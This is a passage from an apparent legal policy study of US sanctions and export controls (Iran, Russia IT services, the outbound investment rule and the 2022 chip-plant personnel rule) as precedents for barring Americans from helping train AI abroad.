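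A single act can lead to a penalty. On the day of the Cameron settlement, OFAC (2021) announced that Schlumberger Rod Lift, a former Schlumberger company in Texas, would pay $160,000 for facilitating one shipment of goods from Canada to China that was ultimately bound for Sudan.

Schlumberger kept working in Iran until June 30, 2013, three years after the conduct prosecutors described had ended, so its work there may not have depended on American approval. It had agreed in 2009 not to pursue new oilfield contracts in Iran, and it decided in 2011 to leave.

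### Companies that kept their Americans out

Halliburton, a Houston oilfield services company, said it had kept Americans out of its Iranian business from the start of the trade ban. It worked in Iran through Halliburton Products and Services Limited, a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Dubai. Halliburton's corporate secretary, Sherry Williams, told a Senate hearing that none of the subsidiary's directors, managers or employees was a US citizen or permanent resident (Senate Commerce Committee, *Halliburton and U.S. Business Ties to Iran*, 2007). Four Britons and a Canadian sat on the board, and the staff of about 133 included 40 Indians and 33 Iranians.

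Three law firms that advised on the sanctions in 1995 concluded that the ban did not apply to foreign subsidiaries that made their own decisions and carried out the work independently. Halliburton's subsidiary dated from 1974 and already had its main office in Dubai, so the parent company may not have needed to change any procedures to let it operate independently.

Halliburton gave the committee a list of the subsidiary's Iranian contracts since September 2001, and their values add up to about $215 million. The largest, worth $44.7 million, was for Total, which had replaced Conoco in 1995. All of the subsidiary's profits came from Iran, and Halliburton included them in its own accounts. Victor Comras, a former State Department sanctions official, cited press reports that foreign subsidiaries of about 35 US companies were active in Iran.

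Critics doubted that the subsidiary was independent. William Thompson, New York City's comptroller, called the idea "laughable" because the subsidiary shared an office and phone and fax numbers with its parent. Williams replied that the shared address was only a registered office and that the staff worked elsewhere in Dubai. Comras also pointed out that several US companies, after insisting for years that they did not control their subsidiaries, had announced that those subsidiaries would stop seeking Iranian business.

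The Justice Department had subpoenaed Halliburton's documents in July 2004 (Oil Change International, *Halliburton Leaves Iran*, 2007). After the hearing, Halliburton told the committee that it had sent its last submission in autumn 2005 and did not know whether the investigation was over.

Halliburton announced in January 2005 that it would take no new work in Iran, and it finished its last contract there in March 2007. Among other reasons, Williams cited shrinking business and the difficulty of operating in Iran. Pressure from investors probably contributed. Thompson advised city pension funds that held about $30 million of Halliburton shares, and his office had submitted a shareholder proposal in 2002 over the risks of working in Iran. General Electric, ConocoPhillips and Cooper Cameron (later Cameron International) promised to withdraw after similar campaigns.

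Williams said that sanctions law would prevent Halliburton from returning to Iran after it left. She did not explain why, but section 560.417 may be the reason, because the parent would have had to reverse its own policy to let the subsidiary resume work there.

For about twelve years, the ban kept Americans out of Halliburton's work in Iran but did not stop the work. The subsidiary could hire experienced people from Britain, India and Iran, and its customers did not need an American's signature. It is less clear how much the subsidiary depended on Halliburton's tools and technical knowledge, which might have been harder to replace than staff. Williams also complained that when Halliburton left a country, foreign rivals such as Schlumberger took over the work. Schlumberger's American manager was still approving equipment for Iran at the time.

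A staff ban is therefore likely to disrupt a foreign business most when the business relies on Americans for decisions or technical help and cannot quickly replace them. Schlumberger's ordering system created that reliance, whereas Halliburton's subsidiary seems to have avoided it. In 2012 Congress extended the Iran ban to foreign companies that US persons own or control. This stopped US companies from using foreign subsidiaries as Halliburton had, but it would not have covered an operator owned by Emiratis.

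The Treasury now uses a different threat, sanctions, to put pressure on companies that Americans neither own nor control. In August 2026 it announced that OFAC could sanction anyone, anywhere, who operates in Iran's technology sector. A foreign company that continues to operate there can still lose its access to the US financial system, even if it employs no Americans.

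## The Russia bans on cloud, software and quantum computing services

The Iran rules ban almost every kind of service, so OFAC never needed to decide which computing work they cover. The US government banned only selected services to Russia, including computing. Those bans are the closest precedent for the wording of an order on AI training, and the withdrawal of American suppliers from Russia gives some idea of the effects such an order could have.

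### An order with blanks to fill in

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14071* (Federal Register, 2022) on April 6, 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, using the emergency he had declared over Russia a year earlier. The order bars US persons "wherever located" from making new investments in Russia and from supplying anyone located there, directly or indirectly, with "any category of services" that the Treasury selects. A facilitation ban, which closely follows the Iran one, also bars them from helping foreign persons do either.

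The ban on services covered no services when Biden signed it. OFAC adds one or more categories at a time by issuing short documents called determinations. It began in May 2022 with accounting, company formation and management consulting, and later added architecture, engineering and petroleum services. Each determination also widens the facilitation ban.

A president could prepare for the Gulf case in the same way, by signing a general order and letting the Treasury add AI training when needed. This would save time only if the president signed the order before the crisis began.

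On September 15, 2022, OFAC extended its Russia service bans to quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers. The ban took effect on October 15. *Prohibitions Related to Certain Quantum Computing Services* (2022) defines the banned services broadly, including web hosting, data processing, custom programming and managing data-processing facilities when related to quantum computing. With "AI training" in place of "quantum computing", the same list would describe much of a cloud operator's work at the Gulf site. The technology was still largely experimental in 2022, so the ban probably disrupted few Russian customers. It is therefore more useful as a model for drafting than as evidence of what such a ban achieves.

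Also on September 15, OFAC made work in Russia's quantum computing sector a ground for sanctions, even against foreigners. It did the same for Iran's technology sector in 2026. A president could ban Americans from assisting AI training abroad and also threaten the Emirati operator with similar sanctions.

### What the 2024 ban covers

OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024) introduced the wider computing ban on June 12, 2024, and the ban took effect on September 12. OFAC (2024) linked it to G7 efforts to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT.

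The first part bans IT consultancy and design. US persons may not advise a Russian company on the hardware it needs, integrate its systems or write custom software for it. The second part bans technical support and cloud-based services, but only for two groups of software:

- enterprise management software, which covers enterprise resource planning (ERP), customer relationship management, business intelligence, supply chain management, data warehouses, maintenance management, project management and product lifecycle management;
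- design and manufacturing software, which covers building information modelling, computer-aided design, computer-aided manufacturing and engineer-to-order software.

The ban applies to Americans wherever they work and whoever employs them. In one of OFAC's examples, an American who works for a company in a third country breaks the ban by helping a Russian company with its human resources software. An American company may still sell that Russian company cloud software for health records. Free web applications such as email and spreadsheets also remain lawful, as do internet access and virtual private networks.

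OFAC's example involves human resources software, which does not appear on its list. OFAC may have had ERP systems in mind, since businesses often buy human resources software as part of one. A support engineer facing a fine could cite the omission to argue, as Exxon did, that the rules gave no fair notice.

The ban does not clearly cover renting out processors. OFAC describes cloud-based services as delivering software over the internet, and the ban applies only to the listed types of software. If a Russian laboratory rented bare servers from an American company to train a model, it would be buying computing power, not ERP software. Export controls might still apply to the rental. An American who wrote the laboratory's training code would be at greater risk, because the ban on design services covers custom programming of any kind.

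The bans cover indirect supply if someone located in Russia ultimately receives the benefit, regardless of who owns the customer. A US company may not deliver accounting software to a foreign reseller that has indicated it will pass the software to a Russian company. But it may provide cloud software to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary for the subsidiary's own business.

That test would work badly in the Gulf. When a San Francisco developer trains its own model in Abu Dhabi, it buys services from the Emirati operator, and its engineers' work mainly benefits the developer in California. A ban on services "to any person located in" the UAE might miss those engineers but cover Americans who maintain payroll software for Emirati hotels. To reach the engineers, the order would have to forbid work on training at the site, regardless of who benefits.

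Both computing bans appear to still be in force. OFAC's web page for the programme, *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions*, listed them in May 2026. In March the president had extended the underlying emergency for another year, in a Federal Register notice that mentions Executive Order 14071. US policy has since softened. MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement* reported that President Trump had waived tariffs and sanctions contained in a law he signed in September, but did not list the computing bans among the measures waived.

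### Exceptions that would defeat an AI ban

Neither computing ban covers services to an entity in Russia that a US person owns or controls. OFAC gave no reason in either determination. It presumably wanted to let American companies keep their Russian subsidiaries' systems running while they operated there or prepared to leave.

In the Gulf case, a president would have to leave this exception out, because it would undo much of the order. If Oracle ran the data centre through an Emirati subsidiary, the ban would not bind the subsidiary, and the exception would let Oracle's American engineers keep supporting it. A developer could set up its own subsidiary and claim the same treatment. The order would then mainly affect Americans who worked for Emirati-owned companies, while some of the firms best able to train a frontier model abroad could continue their work.

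The 2024 ban also excludes services for software that the Commerce Department has authorised for export to Russia. This exclusion is fairly narrow because Russia faces strict export controls. The UAE does not face such controls, so the same exclusion in a ban covering the UAE could exempt work on much of the software used in a training run.

Both bans also exclude services for winding down or selling an entity in Russia that no Russian person owns or controls. The same exclusion in a Gulf order could tempt a foreign developer to present the last weeks of a training run as part of closing its local business.

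### Why three months?

OFAC can give people time to adjust to a ban either by delaying its effective date or by starting it at once and issuing a general licence for winding down. It delayed the 2024 computing ban, so all the listed services stayed lawful under the determination until September 12. On June 12 it also issued a two-month licence for winding down business with the Moscow Exchange, Russia's main stock exchange. The table compares these periods with those for other Russia measures.

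| Measure | Issued | Date business had to stop | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new investment | April 6, 2022 | April 6, 2022 | None |
| Quantum computing services | September 15, 2022 | October 15, 2022 | 30 days |
| Architecture and engineering services | May 19, 2023 | June 18, 2023 | 30 days |
| Moscow Exchange wind-down licence | June 12, 2024 | August 13, 2024 | 62 days |
| IT and software services | June 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 92 days |

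A commentary on sanctions.org, *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071*, calls the three-month delay a notable difference from earlier service bans. OFAC did not explain the delay in the determination. One likely reason is that companies use this software to manage their accounts and stock and can't replace it quickly. Suppliers also had to find the Russian users among their customers. The delay brought the ban's start date close to that of a matching export control on software, which took effect on September 16, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024).

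Many training runs could finish in 92 days, and even the quantum ban's 30-day delay would be too long for a president who wanted to stop a run within a week. But IEEPA doesn't require a delay. The investment ban applied from the day Biden signed it, and Executive Order 14071 overrides contracts that people signed earlier.

An immediate ban with a wind-down licence of perhaps 48 hours would make more sense for the Gulf site. Deciding what the Americans could save would be the hard part. A saved copy of the half-trained model would protect the developer's investment, but it could let the Emirati operator resume the run.

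Some general licences have no end date. On the day it issued the 2024 ban, OFAC amended one of these to let Americans provide IT services for certain agricultural and medical business. Another covers telecommunications. A similar licence for the Gulf site could protect a hospital whose records were stored in the same data centre.

Temporary licences can also last longer than their first deadline suggests. After the United States sanctioned the Russian oil company Lukoil, OFAC licensed talks on the sale of the company's international business, along with related maintenance. By September 2026 that licence was in its eleventh version, which OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists as 131J. Licences can suspend part of a ban immediately. OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026), dated October 9, permits most dealings in Russian diesel that would otherwise be banned, until April 2027.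 An Emirati operator that expected similar relief might keep its cluster ready and wait.

### How the suppliers left

European law prompted the largest cloud companies to begin leaving Russia before the US ban. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of enterprise and design software to companies registered in Russia. Microsoft then warned its customers there that after March 20, 2024 they would lose the affected products and "any data stored in them", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies*. Amazon sent a similar letter, as The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services* reported.

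Microsoft reportedly agreed to postpone the shutdowns. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) reports that they started only in July, four months after the announced date. Microsoft could switch these services off remotely, so the reason for the delay was probably not technical.

The US ban had a clearer effect on smaller suppliers. Qualtrics, an American survey software company, told customers on September 10, 2024 that access from Russia and Belarus would end the next day. Qualtrics' *Important Update* (2024) cites both OFAC's determination and the Commerce Department's export rule, so their effects are hard to separate. The project management services Notion, Coda and ClickUp left too, as did the online whiteboard company Miro. Google cut off BigQuery, its data warehouse, for users in Russia.

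The website builder Wix blocked Russian residents' free and paid accounts and took their sites offline, according to The Moscow Times' *Wix Website Builder Blocks Russian Users as US Sanctions Bite* (2024). Wix is Israeli, but it said the new rules required it to act. It may have been worried about its American staff or about export controls on its software.

Several suppliers did more than the ban seemed to require. The Bell's *New US sanctions hit mid-tier online providers* counted more than a dozen well-known services that left, including collaboration platforms that appeared to qualify for an exemption. Some blocked anyone who had ever paid with a Russian bank card. The Record's *Productivity app Notion to exit Russia, citing US sanctions* reported that Notion closed any workspace with past or present Russian billing details and warned that changing the details would not help. bne IntelliNews'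 *Russian IT sector hit by latest round of US sanctions* blamed the ban's vague wording and estimated that the departures of the website builders Wix and Ecwid affected about 2,500 small and medium-sized businesses.

Vagueness may therefore help a president who wants companies to withdraw quickly, even though it weakens a later case against an individual. But Russia was a small and unpopular market by 2024, so companies gave up little by being cautious. An American company with billions of dollars invested in a Gulf campus would have much more reason to read the order narrowly and ask OFAC for a licence.

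Microsoft has withdrawn from Russia to the point that its main subsidiary there is bankrupt and has dismissed everyone except its director, who lives in the United States, according to *Главная российская «дочка» Microsoft не отвечает на запросы налоговой* (2026) from CNews, a Russian technology news site. Microsoft could have kept supporting the subsidiary under the US ban's exception for American-owned entities.

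### Where the Russian customers went

There is much less evidence on customers. Some received help from their suppliers. ClickUp advised its Russian users to export their data or move it to workspaces abroad, according to www1.ru's *Санкции США* (2024). Softline, a large Russian distributor of Microsoft products, offered to move customers to other services, including its own.

Two years later, Russian companies were still buying a lot of IT services from abroad. They spent 74.6 billion roubles (roughly $900 million) on them in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to central bank figures in CNews' *Импортозамещение дало трещину* (2026). The figures cover suppliers in all countries and do not give the American share separately.

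Part of the growth seems to come from AI. Грачев и Белый (2026), in *Серверный полюс*, an article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia, report that companies are renting computing capacity abroad because fewer graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, are reaching Russia. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service gives a similar account in InternetUA's *Російське імпортозаміщення провалилося* (2026), and adds that Russian companies buy foreign software licences semi-legally through intermediaries in third countries, at considerable extra cost. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian technology as backward, but Izvestia also reports the chip shortage.

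Resellers now sell access to AI models too. Russian businesses spend 100 to 150 million roubles ($1 million to $2 million) a month on unofficial access to foreign models, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026). This market barely existed at the end of 2025. The sums are small, and buying answers from a finished model is much easier to hide than training a new one.

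The suppliers' departure therefore raised costs and forced some customers to switch, but Russian demand for foreign computing continued. The comparison with the Gulf is weakest on who holds the machines. Amazon said in March 2022 that its cloud business had "no data center, infrastructure, or offices in Russia", as S&P Global reported. Its Russian customers used computers in other countries, and Amazon could cut them off without the consent of anyone in Russia. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati operator would still have the chips after the Americans left.

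## The outbound investment rule and Americans who direct foreign companies

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, which rests on IEEPA and took effect on January 2, 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. One of its tests is the amount of computation used to train a model, whereas the Iran and Russia bans apply however much computing a foreign customer uses. The rule also covers Americans in senior jobs at foreign companies, who could otherwise approve investments by those companies that they may not make themselves.

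### Training compute as a legal trigger

In the rule, the Department of the Treasury set three thresholds for the total number of computational operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. The table converts them into training time on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on the first Stargate UAE cluster, at the size Epoch AI projects for it. The times are based on the assumption that each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum.

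| The Chinese company's model used more than | Effect on a US investor | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on the Stargate UAE cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | Must notify the Treasury | 7 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | May not invest | 29 days | 27 hours |

The highest threshold is 10^25 computing operations. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second without stopping would need about 40 million years to reach it.

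The Treasury's draft offered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as possible thresholds for the general ban. Several commenters asked for 10²⁶, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵. The Treasury chose 10²⁵ because that threshold covered a number of Chinese models that it thought mattered for national security. Frontier training runs in late 2026 very probably use far more.

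Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that builds AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, however little compute is used to train it. For other AI, the ban starts at 10²³ training operations if the company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign firms.

A compute threshold is easier to apply to investors than to engineers, because an investor can ask about a company's models before signing. A training run that will end just above 10²⁵ operations stays below the threshold almost until it finishes, so a ban on assisting training would have to cover runs that the developer plans to take past the threshold.

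### Chinese companies, wherever they are

China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is the only country the rule covers so far. But the rule treats a company anywhere in the world as Chinese if Chinese persons hold at least half of its voting rights, board votes or equity. A developer in Abu Dhabi with a Chinese majority owner could therefore fall under the rule, while the Emirati-owned operator in the Gulf case would not.

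The rule applies to investments such as share purchases, joint ventures, new subsidiaries and some loans. For its cost estimate, the Treasury assumed it would affect 318 deals a year. The rule does not cover employment, and a specific exception lets an American engineer at a Chinese laboratory accept shares as pay. Export controls may still limit what the engineer does there.

The Treasury had a legal reason to limit the rule to investments. One commenter argued that the draft's real aim was to control access to American expertise and professional networks, and that IEEPA's exemption for information protected this access. The Treasury replied that the rule regulated only transactions, and that giving a company access to expertise was not a covered transaction. The Treasury therefore did not have to decide how far the exemption protects expert advice, but an order barring American engineers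 from helping to train AI abroad would raise that question.

### What counts as directing

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction* (2024) covers senior Americans at foreign companies. It forbids a US person to "knowingly direct" a foreign company's deal that a US person could not lawfully make.

An American breaks the clause only if they have authority, alone or in a group, to make the company's decisions or take a substantial part in them, and use that authority to order, decide on or approve the deal. Officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities have such authority. An American director who has a vote but plays no part in the decision does not break the clause.

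The draft clause also named senior advisers. The Department of the Treasury removed them after a commenter objected that people who only advise usually lack such authority. It refused to exempt group decisions, because committees make so many investment decisions that an exemption would have excluded much of what the clause was meant to cover.

The Treasury also said that routine approvals, such as an annual budget, staffing or procurement, were unlikely to count. That makes sense for an investment rule, but a training run at a data centre can depend on buying chips and hiring engineers. A president who copied the clause would therefore have to say whether it covered those approvals.

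Under the rule, "knowingly" can cover facts that a person would have discovered through a reasonable and diligent inquiry, so an American director who avoided asking how large a company's model was could still be liable. The penalties in section 1705 apply to the American who directed the deal, not to the foreign company that made it.

### How an American partner steps aside

Suppose an investment fund in Abu Dhabi has five partners, one of them American. The fund wants to buy a tenth of a privately held Chinese company that has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. The American would break the rule by voting for the purchase.

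The rule offers a way out called recusal, a formal withdrawal from a decision so that foreign colleagues can lawfully make it. To qualify, the American must do all of the following:

1. Stay out of the fund's formal approval process, which means casting no vote and making no recommendation.
2. Leave the deal documents alone, without reviewing, editing, commenting on, approving or signing them.
3. Take no part in negotiations with the Chinese company.

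An American who fails at any one of these loses the exception. One who skipped the vote but corrected a clause in the draft contract would have to argue that making the correction did not use authority to direct the deal. Speaking against the purchase could also lose the exception, since advice to reject a deal is still a recommendation. Such advice would not amount to approving the deal, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell the American to say nothing.

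The American can return once the purchase is complete. The Treasury limited the clause to the decision to invest, so it doesn't cover later management and oversight. The partner could therefore start advising the Chinese company a week after the deal closed, even though managerial help is one of the benefits the Treasury wanted to deny such companies.

Recusal works here only because Emiratis control the fund. Under the rule, a fund's parents include its general partner (the party legally responsible for running it), its investment adviser and anyone with more than half of the votes. Any parent that is a US person must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the purchase. In judging those steps, the Treasury will consider whether the parent used its shareholder rights, trained staff and audited compliance, among other things. A US company could not leave a foreign subsidiary to make forbidden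 deals independently, as Halliburton did in Iran.

### How far down the staff a ban reaches

The Justice Department's data security rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), also includes a directing ban. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, and restricts deals that give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to government-related data or large collections of Americans' sensitive data. For genomes, "large" means data on more than 100 people. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Bulk Sensitive Personal and U.S. Government-Related Data*.

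The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* includes nine examples from the Justice Department of what does and does not count as directing. An American senior manager who approves a foreign company's forbidden data deal has directed it. So has an American who gets a foreign affiliate's procedures changed to allow such deals, as under the Iran rules.

Lenders and suppliers of infrastructure face fewer restrictions. A US bank may finance the foreign company. An American employee may sign for the property where the company makes its prohibited data deals, as long as the employee has no role in those deals. An American company that owns an undersea cable does not direct what its customers send through it. If a training ban followed these examples, an American could lend the Gulf operator money or approve the lease on its building without violating the ban.

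This directing clause has no recusal exception of its own, but an executive who took no part in a deal could hardly have directed it.

OFAC restricts Americans who work for foreign employers even less under another IEEPA order, Executive Order 13959, as amended in June 2021. The order forbids US persons to buy or sell the publicly traded securities of Chinese companies listed for their links to the military or to surveillance technology. But OFAC's FAQ 903 allows Americans employed by foreign companies to take part in or facilitate such trades for their employer in the ordinary course of their jobs. The trade must not ultimately benefit a US person or be a wilful attempt at evasion. Further guidance in OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions* lets an American who manages a foreign fund approve the fund's purchases.

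OFAC does not explain this leniency, but the measures' different purposes may. The securities order keeps American money out of the listed companies, and a foreign fund invests foreign money. The outbound rule is also meant to deny Chinese companies the contacts, prestige and managerial help that often come with American investors, so an American's involvement in the decision matters more.

The table compares how the three designs treat Americans who work for a foreign company when it makes a deal that a US person could not.

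| American's role | Facilitation ban (Iran) | Directing ban (outbound rule) | Securities ban (Chinese military companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who approves the deal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Analyst who prepares the deal but has no say in the decision | Forbidden | Usually allowed | Allowed |
| Clerk who only records the deal afterwards | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

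At the Gulf site, a ban on facilitation could cover an engineer who restarts a failed training job. A ban on directing would cover only the few Americans senior enough to approve the run, and a ban with OFAC's exception for ordinary employment might cover none of the operator's American staff.

Executives can usually tell from their own jobs whether a directing ban applies to them, so they would find it harder to argue in court, as Exxon did, that the government gave no fair notice.

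### What Congress changed in December 2025

Congress wrote parts of the Treasury's programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, Title LXXXV of the defence act for fiscal 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The new law did not immediately change the existing rule, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), but it gave the programme express statutory authority. The programme should therefore depend less on a president being willing to renew the emergency every year, whereas a new order against assisting AI training would lack that authority.

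The Treasury has 450 days from the signing to write new regulations, the law firm Pillsbury notes, which gives it until March 2027. Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* says the 2024 rule stays in effect until the new regulations come out. Unless the Treasury finishes early, the compute thresholds and the recusal exception will stay the same through the end of 2026.

The new regulations will cover more technologies and more countries. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as additions, and Venezuela while it remains under the Maduro regime. The UAE is not on the list, but if the Treasury keeps its ownership test, the rule could soon apply to a Russian-owned AI company in Dubai.

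### The foreign business carries on

At the Abu Dhabi fund, recusal protects the American partner, but the other four partners can still approve the purchase and give the Chinese company the same amount of money.

The Department of the Treasury accepted that drawback. Commenters had worried that the clause would in effect stop Americans from holding executive jobs at foreign companies. The Treasury answered that Americans could keep such jobs, partly because they could recuse themselves from forbidden deals. Without that option, a foreign company might avoid hiring American executives.

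The same arrangement looks much worse for a president who wants to stop a training run, because if the Emirati operator's American chief executive withdrew from the decision, an Emirati deputy could approve the run the same day.

A president could also require Americans to withdraw from technical work, as well as from decisions. They could still lawfully avoid punishment by withdrawing, but the operator would lose their help. Its remaining staff could replace an executive's vote immediately but might need weeks to replace an engineer who knew why the training job kept failing.

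## The 2022 rule that pulled Americans out of Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US government restricted what Americans could do for China's most advanced chip plants, including technical work. The rule is the closest thing to an experiment on whether barring people from helping a foreign operation can stop it. American engineers began leaving within a week, but the plants kept running.

BIS issued the restriction under ECRA, the export control statute, rather than IEEPA. ECRA has the same maximum criminal penalties but gives the government less power over people. It requires no emergency, but it covers what US persons do only in connection with a short list of foreign activities: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, maritime nuclear projects, and certain military, security and intelligence services. The last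 item covered only military intelligence until December 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) explained in a proposal. To restrict work on memory chips, BIS therefore had to connect the chips to weapons.

### What counts as support

BIS has restricted Americans' help with foreign weapons programmes since 1991. The current version is section 744.6 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*. Without a licence, no US person may "support" certain weapons work or certain countries' military intelligence. Support means any of the following:

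- shipping an item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country, while knowing that it will serve one of those uses;
- facilitating such a shipment or transfer;
- performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of those uses.

The last item covers almost any job, including repairs, financing and negotiation.

Section 744.6 applies because of who does the work, whereas most export controls apply because a product comes from the United States or depends on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) rewrote the section to clearly cover foreign goods outside the ordinary export rules. An American who services a Japanese machine with no American parts may therefore need a licence, while a Japanese colleague doing the same job does not.

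Before the 2021 rule, Americans needed a licence for services they knew would "directly assist" a weapons programme. The rule also removed the word "directly", which had given people in supporting roles an easy defence.

### "Is informed" notices

The need to prove knowledge was still a problem for BIS, because an engineer at a memory plant may not know who will buy the chips. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it even harder to tell.

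BIS can get around this with an "is informed" notice, which tells people they need a licence for a particular activity because it could involve support for one of the listed uses. They then need the licence even if they know of no link to weapons. BIS can notify a named person or company directly, or publish a notice in the Federal Register. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct an individual notice, which can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. A letter can also work quickly against an AI company, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

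The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) notified all US persons at once through a published notice. It announced the rule on Friday, October 7, 2022, without a public comment period, and the restrictions on people took effect the following Wednesday. US persons now needed a licence to ship equipment to Chinese plants that made chips beyond certain technical levels, to facilitate such shipments, or to service equipment there. BIS would normally refuse the licence, but it promised to consider plants owned by American and allied companies case by case.

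The table compares the levels in the notice with what China's three largest chipmakers were doing, as reported in Sixth Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions*, an article first published by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Smaller nanometre figures and more layers mean more advanced chips.

| Type of chip | Level covered by the notice | Chinese producer | Its technology at the time |
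|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | 14 or 16 nanometres, or smaller | SMIC | Mass-producing 14 nanometres, developing 10 and 7 |
| NAND flash (storage) | 128 layers or more | Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) | Mass-producing 128 layers, planning to try 232 |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18 nanometres or smaller | ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) | Making 19 nanometres as of 2020, developing 17 |

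The notice listed no plants, and an official said the department would not publish a list, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same*. Companies therefore had to work out for themselves which customers the notice covered.

### The first weeks

The companies that make chipmaking machines reacted first. Their machines need constant maintenance, and their engineers often work inside customers' plants. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun withdrawing staff from YMTC or were preparing to. An investor told Caixin that all of Lam's engineers at its Chinese customers had left the country. According to The China Project, American toolmakers withdrew their support staff from almost every Chinese plant they served, including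 those of SMIC and CXMT.

These companies are US persons themselves, so they could not safely have replaced an American engineer with an Indian one on the same contract. As a result, their customers lost foreign engineers as well as American ones.

ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, had more freedom because the notice bound its American staff but not the parent company. ASML told its US employees, including green-card holders, not to serve customers in China "directly or indirectly" until further notice, according to Pan, Cao and Qu in *Tech war*. Under the notice, the company could still send Dutch engineers.

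Chinese companies acted too, although the notice did not bind them. Naura, a Beijing equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop research and development work immediately, a source told the South China Morning Post (Pan, in *Tech war*). YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed on October 24 (*China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave*, 2022). Another chipmaker, in Shanghai, told its American staff to work from home while it negotiated the departure of several who would not give up their passports. It also withdrew a job offer to an American, according to Fudzilla.

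A person briefed on YMTC's decision told the Financial Times that resigning was also the right move given the employees' "personal risk". The threat to individuals therefore influenced a foreign employer, even though BIS could not order it to dismiss anyone. An Emirati operator might also send its American engineers home to protect them, or to stay on good terms with its American suppliers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain the notice's scope until October 28, when its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) said the notice covered people who authorised deliveries of equipment, carried them out or serviced the equipment. It did not cover clerical work, or development and production work not directly related to supplying or servicing particular items, unless the person knew of a violation. An American who designed memory chips at YMTC might not have needed a licence,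 but by then YMTC had reportedly asked its core American staff to leave.

The same thing happened two years later, when a vague rule made American software suppliers withdraw from Russia further than it required. The withdrawal from the chip plants was faster, probably because an engineer risked prison and the employer could remove that risk with a single email.

### How many Americans left?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the Americans affected. The best-documented figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which found 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies (Jeong, *What about US export controls*). Almost all of them had moved to China after years in Silicon Valley, according to Mezha.Media. Nikkei Asia estimated more broadly that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals (Gordon (2022), *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working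 in China’s semiconductor firms*). Both figures cover people who might have had to leave or change jobs, whether or not they did.

According to Evertiq, the market research firm IDTechEx wrote of "mass withdrawals" of American workers from Chinese chip companies. Social media users claimed that the Biden administration had forced every American in the Chinese chip industry to resign or give up their citizenship. The China Project called claims of forced resignation inaccurate, but said many Americans had apparently resigned or were considering it.

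The evidence from individual companies suggests smaller numbers. The Financial Times' sources said that several employees had already left YMTC, but not how many more would go. According to Asia Financial, the company's chief executive, Simon Yang, reportedly a US passport holder, had stepped down before BIS announced the rule, so his departure is weak evidence of its effect. Communications Today noted that no Chinese chip company had published how many Americans it employed. BIS expected only five extra licence applications a year under the main part of the notice, but people who expect a refusal may not apply, so this figure is a poor guide to departures.

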